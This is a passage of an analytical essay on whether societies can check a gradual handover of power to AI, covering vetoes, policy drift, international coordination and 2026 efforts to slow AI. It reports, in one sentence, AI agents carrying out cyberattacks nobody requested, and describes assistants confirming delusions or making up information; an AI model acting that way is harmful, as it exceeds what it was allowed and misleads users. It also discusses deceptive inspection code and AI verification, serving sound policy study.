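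Drift also creates opponents. Galvin and Hacker studied four American policies and found that groups hurt by drift adapted, and that new groups formed to represent people whom the old ones served badly. Because they couldn't get the original rule changed, these groups usually looked for ways around it, often in places where their opponents couldn't block them. Congress eventually passed major reforms of health care and welfare, but not of labour law or disability insurance. Galvin and Hacker deliberately chose some cases that ended in reform and some that didn't, so the even split doesn't show how often drifting policies get repaired.

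They also found that voters rarely lead such efforts. People find it hard to get angry about a law that didn't pass, because they first have to work out what would have happened if it had. A loss of human control through drift would be similarly hard to campaign against, since the official's signature would still be on every letter.

Legislators can reduce drift by writing rules about results. A minimum wage, for example, can rise automatically with prices. The welfare law could require officials to spend at least ten minutes on each claim, or could suspend the use of AI whenever they spend less. The player at 8 would then need the others' consent to let the effect move to 7, so their vetoes would help protect human control. But someone would still have to choose a good measure and check it honestly, because an official can spend ten minutes on a claim without thinking about it.

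### Changes that need nobody's permission

A veto can stop only changes that need permission. A law giving an AI system a minister's powers would need permission, as would a new power station. But much of the handover to AI that Kulveit and colleagues describe would not. A company already has the right to buy an AI system and stop hiring graduates. Likewise, a politician is free to ask a chatbot how to vote, and readers are free to switch from newspapers to AI summaries.

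A government usually has to pass a new law to prevent any of this, and every veto player must agree to it. The vetoes that make it hard to give AI authority by law therefore also make it hard to keep AI out. Each of the ten firms in the earlier example could delegate without asking anyone, but a single veto player could block a law requiring all ten to hold back.

Whether an action needs permission depends on the law, which varies by country. In Germany, employers generally need the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before they introduce technology that can monitor staff. This gives workers a veto over some uses of AI. Drug companies can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, so delay keeps the medicine off the market. Most AI products don't need such approval, so they stay on sale while legislators delay.

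Even where a rule requires a person's permission, people can often comply with it after that person has stopped making the real decision. In most countries, only licensed professionals may prescribe certain drugs. Doctors have good reason to defend that rule, and it may last for decades. But a doctor who accepts an AI system's recommendation every time still complies with the rule, even though the system is in effect choosing the drugs.

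Deadlock can also move decisions to people who don't need a legislature's approval. Tsebelis argues that judges and officials have more freedom to interpret the law when there are many veto players, because the legislature struggles to overrule them. In his example of European integration, the European Court of Justice made many of the most important decisions while the member states could act only by unanimity, and its role declined after they began to use majority voting in the 1980s. He calls the evidence for this part of his theory preliminary. If he is right and judges and officials come to rely on AI, a deadlocked parliament would leave more to the AI's judgement.

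Some writers want to add vetoes to protect human control. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that governments will neglect slow dangers because visible crises attract more attention, and that people will lose the skills they need to challenge AI. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for institutions that work on prevention, which only a supermajority could change. Sahoo would also require human deliberation on the most important decisions, and accepts that both measures would be slow and wasteful.

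In the paper's simulation, milder safeguards delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. The simulation illustrates the argument, but it is poor evidence of how long real institutions have. The proposal could also suffer from drift, because if cutting a budget takes a supermajority, so does raising it, and the budget could buy less as experts' salaries rose. Officials' deliberation could also amount to reading an AI's summary and agreeing with it.

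### Who held a veto in 2026

Americans used local vetoes against AI infrastructure on 3 November 2026. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data centre construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B). Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

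Olson's argument helps explain why these campaigns succeeded. The burdens of a data centre fall heavily on one town, whose residents can meet, share the work and see the site for themselves. Most of the people who use the AI live elsewhere and may never hear about the vote. The companies had a lot of money at stake, but they needed permission to build, and the residents only had to refuse. This roughly matches Tsebelis's account of a referendum, which adds the typical voter to the list of veto players.

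That veto covered land in one place, not how companies train AI, what they use it for, or whether the town's own employers rely on it. A developer that one town refuses can try another, and as with Hanson's 100 laboratories, the most willing place may decide the outcome. But large data centres need sites with a great deal of power, so enough refusals could make them slower and more expensive to build. Investors seem to see politics as a serious obstacle. When technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterms, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that one of their worries was whether the Democrats' victory would slow construction.

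The votes also fit what Galvin and Hacker found about people who can't get the main rule changed and look for a place where their opponents can't stop them. But some of the votes may not have been about human control. Someone who voted against a data centre because of its water use might also have voted against a bottling plant.

The European Union's legislature approved rules for AI and then delayed some of them. The AI Act of 2024 places duties on developers and users of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in certain regulated products a year later. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, an amendment that took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, postponed that deadline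 by 16 months to 2 December 2027 and the second by a year to 2 August 2028.

This time the vetoes favoured restraint, because the duties would begin automatically unless both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed to postpone them. Either could have kept the original date by refusing, but both agreed to the delay. The automatic start protected the duties against inaction, but not against lawmakers changing their minds.

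The delay was reasonable in some respects, since the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and enforcing vague duties might have done more harm than good. But the delay also fits Olson's argument. In 2025 the heads of more than 40 large European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause. The duties would have benefited job applicants and borrowers, most of whom didn't know that a computer would be assessing them.

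The postponement applied only to the duties, so employers and banks didn't have to wait until December 2027 to use the systems. By the time the rules apply, the labour market and the banking industry will have had 16 more months to reorganise around those systems. The 2024 Act also exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. A later start would therefore tend to exempt more systems.

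The same amendment shows that the veto players could act quickly when they agreed. It banned AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake naked pictures of people, and the European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply. Few people were willing to defend such apps in public, but many more would oppose a general limit on how far companies may rely on AI.

American opinion polls show a much broader interest, but one with far less power. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data published *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, which based that conclusion on a comparison of five surveys. In one of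 them, a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These people held no veto over the pace of AI, because companies didn't need their permission to develop it. A federal law to slow development would have to pass the House, usually win 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and get the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The status quo here is a rate of change, so if any one of these veto players prefers it to the proposed law, AI goes on developing just as fast.

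The majority may also be weaker than it looks. Of the roughly 170 million adults who think AI is moving too fast, some may want a ban, others safety tests, and others only protection for their own occupation. Many would lose something from any particular law and can't tell how much. The poll doesn't show what they would give up to slow AI down, or whether the issue would change their vote.

Public opinion can still influence veto players through elections, especially if candidates believe that the issue of AI will decide how people vote. In the towns that rejected data centres, voters could decide on them directly, and most voted against them. They could not vote directly on AI itself, because the United States doesn't hold national referendums.

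## Whether enough actors can coordinate to restrain competition

Even if Americans could vote to slow AI down, developers in other countries could carry on. A country that holds back alone makes the whole sacrifice and may achieve nothing except losing its lead. Restraint therefore depends on whether enough governments and companies can agree to hold back together. Hanson and Mowshowitz doubt that they can, whereas Davidson thinks an agreement would take only a few people and should be fairly easy.

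### Three ways to keep competition from deciding

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming. Such a future need not be bad. He argues that a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could each prevent it.

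A world government would have a monopoly on legitimate force, so it could ban a practice that gives its users an advantage and punish anyone who adopted it. Countries might create one by gradually ceding power to international bodies, or one country might conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar acceleration might raise the share of China or the United States from about 15% to 95%. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and a world government would have to last.

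Strong multilateral coordination could have the same effect without a central ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed to limit the number of fishing licences. They divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for their starting places and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves, which was probably easier than it would be for countries, because a fisher who took the wrong spot was likely to meet the person whose turn it was.

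A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, because communities could live as they liked without rivals displacing them. Some people on the Andaman Islands kept foraging long after farmers had taken most of the good land elsewhere, because farmers had no ships that could reach them. North Korea is a partial modern example, with an economy about a twentieth the size of South Korea's but nuclear weapons and artillery that give it far more influence than its economy would. Such defences protect territory, but they would do little for a bank or newspaper whose customers prefer an automated rival.

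Assadi uses these conditions to set a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He doesn't put figures on these probabilities. If each were 0.6, meaning each condition had a 40% chance of arising, the chance that competition decides the future would be at least 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. For the bound to fall below 5%, each condition would need more than a 63% chance of arising.

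The word "given" matters because the rivalries that prevent a world government may also prevent strong coordination. If the second probability is 0.8 instead of 0.6, the bound rises to 0.29.

The bound also assumes that competition always wins when all three conditions are missing, which may be too strong, since many companies have slack and competition sometimes produces outcomes people want. Assadi adds that anyone who thinks extinction or an AI takeover might come first should lower the estimate accordingly. The formula is most useful for testing confident optimism. Someone who is almost sure that humanity will choose its future should be able to explain which condition they expect to hold and why.

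### When two rivals can keep an agreement

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson writes that the leaders of the main states and AI companies very likely face an "iterated prisoners dilemma", which allows stable cooperation. A prisoner's dilemma is a collective action problem with two actors, in this case rivals who can either race or hold back. If the situation repeats, each can punish the other for racing, which may make holding back worthwhile.

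The result depends on three payoffs per round and on the weight given to the future. Each rival gets the reward, R, if both hold back, and the punishment, P, if both race. A rival that races while the other holds back gets the temptation, T. The weight on the future, w, is how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. It is lower if a leader is impatient or if there may be no next round.

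Suppose both rivals hold back until one of them races, and then both race forever. A rival that breaks the agreement gains T − R once and loses R − P in every later round. Those later rounds have a combined weight of w + w² + w³ + …, which equals w/(1 − w). Holding back is therefore worthwhile if T − R is no more than (R − P) × w/(1 − w), which simplifies to:

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. A rival that races gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round. At a weight of 0.5, all the later rounds together count as much as the present one, so the total loss equals the gain.

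AI could raise the threshold or lower the weight on future payoffs. If racing alone for one round were worth 21 instead of 5, perhaps because it gave a huge military lead, the threshold would be 18/20 = 0.9. A permanent lead would also end the game, since the loser could no longer punish anyone. Suppose there is a 40% chance each year that someone gains a permanent lead, and that leaders care 90% as much about next year as about this one. The weight is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, just above the 0.5 threshold for the original payoffs. If the chance rises to 50%, the weight falls to 0.45 and the agreement fails.

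Secret cheating is also more tempting. If the other side takes n rounds to notice and start punishing, the cheat collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes wⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

| Rounds of cheating before the punishment starts | Weight on the future needed (payoffs 5, 3 and 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Even if rivals give the future more weight than the threshold requires, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. If each rival expects the other to race, racing is still its best response, however much both care about the future. Davidson is right that repetition helps, but the leaders also need some reason to expect restraint from one another.

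### How many have to agree

Larger groups are more fragile if everyone has to comply. Suppose each actor independently keeps an agreement with a probability of 95%.

| Actors who must all comply | Chance that all comply at 95% each | Reliability each would need for an 86% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 98.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.2% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.8% |

This supports Davidson if only three actors matter. But he also describes dozens of people controlling the leading states and companies. If 36 people each independently had a 95% chance of complying, there would be only a 16% chance that all of them would. The scenario he presents against his own view has about 20 leading companies and several rival blocs.

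Davidson answers that governments can regulate companies. If the US government can bind every American developer and the Chinese government every Chinese one, the agreement that matters is between the two governments. That is an advantage, but each government must still get the agreement past the domestic actors who can block it. Each must also enforce it at home, because the number of parties that must cooperate falls only if enforcement works.

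The calculation is also too pessimistic for agreements that can survive some cheating. An agreement among 20 actors that can survive two cheats holds 92% of the time. Whether AI agreements could tolerate cheats depends on how much harm a single cheat can do. A company that secretly automates its customer service has little effect on others' restraint, but one that secretly builds a system that can design its own successors may be enough to break the agreement.

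Actors' decisions to comply also depend on one another. If rivals see one company break an agreement, they may all leave it. But if they see everyone else complying and know that violators will be punished, each may be much more than 95% likely to comply. The number of actors therefore matters less than whether they can observe and punish one another.

### Private information, commitment and verification

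Rivals may also fail to reach an agreement that would benefit all of them. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon's work on why states fight wars that both sides could have avoided.

Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both agree that the stronger country has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 50 from fighting and the weaker one 30. Any division that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 is then better for both than war. But if the stronger country puts its chance of winning at 75% and the weaker one puts that chance at 40%, the stronger country wants at least 65 and the weaker one will concede at most 50, so they fight.

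AI developers have a similar problem. A company that believes it is far ahead has little reason to accept equal limits, and its rivals can't check whether it is ahead because the most advanced models and methods are secret. Revealing them would settle the question but also help the rivals catch up. Assadi suggests that cryptography might help. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a company might prove that a training run stayed below an agreed size without showing what it was training.

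AI could also do some of the negotiating. *On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay about the Choice Transition, suggests that AI assistants could negotiate far more deals than people have time for and bring the results back to them for approval. Each side could brief a temporary AI negotiator on its secrets, and both sides could delete their negotiators after reaching a deal.

Commitment is harder, because a country may keep its word only until it becomes stronger. In the land dispute, the stronger country could take its 60% and use the extra resources to demand more. A country that slows its AI work while a rival is ahead faces the same danger. Assadi discusses a proposal for countries to put large sums in escrow and forfeit them if they break a treaty. A more speculative idea is a "treaty bot", a robot that rivals would build together to enforce their agreement.

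The rivals would have to trust software that an enemy helped to write. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, ran a nuclear disarmament challenge with the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Entrants had to write inspection software that would seem to work in tests but then accept fake warheads as real, letting a country get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. The winning program changed how many bytes it analysed during a real inspection, so an object with very little fissile material could pass.

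AI inspectors might see everything in a rival's laboratory and report only whether it was keeping the agreement. But Davidson, arguing against his own view, describes a scenario in which one country's AI would have to examine another's training data and code to be sure that nobody had hidden anything. The second country refuses because it fears the inspector will pass on what it learns, so each AI would have to be verified before it could verify the other.

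Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve this by sharing their code, so that each can prove what it will do. Assadi isn't convinced, because future systems may be as hard to read as today's neural networks, and technology may favour deception as easily as openness. AI will probably help actors negotiate agreements before it helps them trust that others will comply.

### How countries saved the ozone layer

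The Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of countries acting together to restrain a profitable industry. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

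The designers of the Montreal Protocol dealt with several of the problems above. The treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, so the first to join didn't risk acting alone. Developing countries got ten more years to comply, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to pay their extra costs through a fund. China and India joined soon afterwards.

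The trade measures made staying out of the treaty expensive. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty and, later, stop selling CFCs to them. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Suppose a country gains 2 by staying out but loses 5 times the members' share of its trade in these goods. It does better by joining once members account for more than 40% of that trade. Each country that joins therefore gives those still outside more reason to join.

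Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-destroying substances several times, and rich countries had to phase out CFCs almost completely by 1996. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the treaty, and countries have phased out nearly 99% of the substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

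Members have sometimes failed to comply. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years, although countries reported almost no production. The next year, researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell quickly, though the violators had already gained several years' advantage.

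Coordinating to protect the ozone layer was easier than coordinating on AI in many ways. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell the substitutes too. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if no other country cut CFCs, so the country with the most influence had no incentive to cheat. No country's military strength depended on having better refrigerators than its enemy. A few cheats would also do little damage, and scientists could measure the result by sampling the air.

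AI is also harder to govern internationally than nuclear energy. According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials that only some countries have, whereas "AI" covers a huge range of uses. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, but dangerous AI may be neither. The countries that created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had also recently seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The article argues that international organisations are poorly suited to a field in which private companies do most of the work and hold most of the data.

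Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to a controlled chemical, because they are physical goods that inspectors can count. In principle, countries could sell them only to countries that accept limits on AI, much as the IAEA helps countries with civilian nuclear power but withholds aid from those it finds trying to build a bomb. So far, the most prominent restrictions on chip sales have been American export controls, which aim to keep powerful chips from China. These controls may slow China down, but they offer it little reward for accepting limits of its own.

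### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI may soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people can understand or control. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. These tools would make a slowdown possible without committing anyone to it.

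Such a statement can still affect what rivals expect of one another. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Engineers who would join others in accepting a slowdown now know that more than a thousand people at the leading companies have publicly recognised the same problem.

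Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September and proposed slowing AI development. His two main reasons were that AI's growing ability to build better AI had sped up progress since about that summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

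Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Of the three steps, this one does most to shorten the time a company could cheat unnoticed, so an agreement can hold even if companies care less about the future. It works only if the evaluators can see enough and are free to report what they see.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued the companies. They argue that an agreement among the main rivals to slow down breaks antitrust law and makes subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could kill everyone if powerful companies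 control its safety through "private self-serving agreements".

The suit exposes a real difficulty, because antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to compete less, and an agreement to improve AI more slowly could save them a great deal of money whether or not it made anyone safer. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate the talks or at least make them legally possible. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". But if the law allows each company to slow down only by itself, the companies are in the same position as the ten firms at the start.

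That autumn, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called agreement on federal AI rules "almost unimaginable this year". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the former czar, David Sacks, told the companies they could slow down without asking for anything in return. He thinks liability for harmful products, rather than government approval, should discipline AI companies. But a company that expects to lose the race by slowing down may decide to risk a lawsuit instead.

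In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader measures to pace development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. He still opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

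He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" and writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

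The effect on AI as a whole was probably much smaller. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. He thinks his estimate is slightly too low (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The waiting periods look more useful, including a 14-day one Anthropic is adopting as an experiment.

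| Waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and the second row generously assumes the rule covers every small improvement. Still, they illustrate how a delay can greatly harm one company while hardly affecting everyone else. Anthropic may lose much of its lead during a six-week delay while its rivals keep working.

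Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risks very small. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. This resembles the strategy in the repeated game, except that the United States would cooperate first, before knowing how China would respond.

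Amodei also hopes that companies will compete to be safer. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits the method works best for the leading company, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks competition on safety doesn't justify speeding up the field if even the safest company's standards are much too low.

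Leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for strict limits on the day Amodei's second essay appeared. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Sacks called Amodei's new plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry bends rules, or the officials who enforce them, to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Just Security's article had already argued that large AI companies ask for regulation partly because they hope it will raise their competitors' costs.

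A rule can protect both the public and the companies that asked for it, so the companies' motives don't settle whether it is a good rule. A more useful question is who the rule would burden. Audits and risk assessments have large fixed costs, which a company with billions in revenue can afford more easily than a new competitor. A waiting period for models much more capable than their predecessors would mainly restrict the leading companies, and could give others time to catch up. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore stronger against the audits and risk assessments in Amodei's plan than against the waiting period.

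By early December, Anthropic's firmest commitments were the evaluators, the training delay and the 14-day wait, none of which required a rival to do anything. This is some evidence that leaders care about restraint, but not yet that they can enforce it on one another.

### Who would check an authority strong enough to restrain everyone

Concentrating power is the easiest way to reduce the number of actors who must agree. *On the emergence of history's reins* suggests that if AI takes people's jobs and leaves fewer people with power, those people will find it easier to coordinate. But this may bring about the power concentration that Davidson and Hadshar fear.

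A world government would take this coordination furthest. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warned that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. It could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and neither its rulers nor its subjects would see a better-run country that might make them want change. People under a bad national government can compare it with others, and some can leave.

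Assadi therefore suspects that it is more promising to promote agreements between countries than a world government. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, also want to divide power over AI among several centres that check one another. The ozone treaty worked roughly like this, with many governments enforcing it through their own trade rules and independent scientists measuring the air.

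But AI may require much closer supervision than CFCs did. To catch a single laboratory secretly building a dangerous system, inspectors might need access to every large data centre and the power to shut any of them down. If many countries had to approve each shutdown, one of them could withhold approval to protect its own companies. A single body with the power to act alone could exempt its own AI projects while stopping everyone else's, and the people it had restrained would have only weaker systems to help them detect this.

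## Whether a handover of decisions to AI can be noticed and reversed

If countries and companies can't agree to hold back, people may still be able to undo a bad handover once they see its results. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson is fairly hopeful that they could. He argues that an AI takeover or a coup may not be noticed until it is too late, and that whoever is behind it will fight any resistance. Gradual disempowerment, he argues, would instead take years, and people could study it as it happened, use powerful AI to help, and respond much more effectively than they could today. He therefore suggests leaving most work on the problem until later.

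He adds that if everyone were losing out, they would all have an extremely strong incentive to fix it. But that incentive would be strongest near the end, when people had the least influence left.

Kulveit is less hopeful. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), he describes how people avoid the problem when he raises it. If he asks about the economy, they say that the state will redistribute the money. If he asks about the state, they count on voters or on culture. He calls this a shell game because each answer assumes that some other system still serves people. Other people "flinch". They follow the argument until it becomes uncomfortable and then drop it, sometimes by leaving the matter to future AI. He also thinks local incentives favour carrying on, since few people have a job that rewards them for stopping.

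Kulveit's evidence comes from his own conversations, so it applies more to AI researchers than to the public. But it exposes a gap in Davidson's argument. A slow process gives people more time, but they still have to use it. If they plan to ask AI for help, someone has to ask the question, believe an unwelcome answer and be able to act on it.

### When a loss becomes permanent

The opening section defines a loss of collective control as permanent only if people have no realistic means of reversing it. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to this outcome into three steps: people transfer important authority to AI, their influence shrinks, and then they lose the means of restoring it. Each step needs its own evidence. Proof that a ministry relies on AI for most of its decisions would establish only the first.

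"Realistic" excludes rights that are too damaging to use, such as directors' right to overrule their company's AI when doing so would wreck the company. It can include routes that are slow or expensive. One failed attempt to reverse a loss doesn't make it permanent, though Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control by giving up after their first failure.

Four obstacles can prevent a reversal. People may not notice what they have lost. They may no longer have the skills to do the work themselves. They may depend on the system so heavily that removing it would do more harm than keeping it. Those who gain from the arrangement may block any change. A better warning system helps only with the first obstacle, and a training programme only with the second.

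### Not noticing

According to Chin and colleagues, the sensing part of a control loop can fail because its information is distorted, too coarse or too late, or because its sensors stop working altogether. For example, a national average can hide the collapse of one occupation, and unemployment figures show job losses only after they have happened.

Davidson expects some harms to be easy to see. He thinks people exploited by AI will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who use it well will flourish and others will copy them. This works only if people can tell which group they are in.

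*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a handover of decisions to AI can be noticed and reversed. The study analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

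One study calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, rating each conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales.

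| Kind of potential | What might happen | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion | The AI's values replace the user's | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI |
| Action distortion | The user acts against their own values | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, in several areas of life |

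Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each still occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. At this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and sent them almost unchanged.

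The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, of action distortion in 0.018%, and of value judgement distortion in none. These figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking the AI's advice may never go back to say so.

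Users gave a higher share of thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential to harm them than to conversations on average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, and most of these users kept believing them. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, since many regretted it. People seem to notice that they sent a bad message much more readily than that they hold a false belief, probably because someone replies to the message.

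To study the trend, the researchers classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards riskier topics doesn't fully explain the rise, because rates also rose within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it happened over several months, so the researchers don't think the releases alone explain it. Vulnerable people may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more likely to leave ratings.

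The exact rates are also somewhat uncertain because other Claude models classified the conversations. More than 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is good for spotting broad patterns but less reliable for measuring very rare events. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe reality distortion cases.

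### What single conversations can't show about a society

The study shows that an AI assistant can weaken some people's individual control, and that they may thank it for doing so. It can't show whether a society is losing collective control, because that can happen even when each member keeps individual control. For example, the owners of the ten firms could each have an accurate, honest conversation with an AI about whether to delegate. Every conversation would be rated "none", but the firms would still all end up worse off.

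Software development illustrates the same problem. It made up about 40% of the conversations and had some of the lowest rates of disempowerment potential, yet it is one of the areas where people have handed over the most work. A programmer who asks for working code and gets it isn't deceived, even if programmers across the industry are losing the ability to write it themselves.

Sharma and colleagues suggest one way individual cases could add up. Before AI competes with people directly, people who work with AI will probably compete with people who work without it. If those using AI produce more, but their work reflects their values less well, a growing share of the economy and culture will come from work that nobody fully intended.

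Whether individual effects add up also depends on their direction. Suppose a chatbot changes how 100,000 people vote. If each person is equally likely to move either way, the changes nearly cancel out, leaving a typical net shift of about 300 people. If they all move the same way, the net shift is 100,000. A study that assessed each conversation separately would find the same rate of influence in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to compare what the chatbot told different people about the same subject.

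### Lost skills

People can notice a problem and still be unable to take the work back. Some evidence for this comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI was the cause, the doctors lost some of their skill within months.

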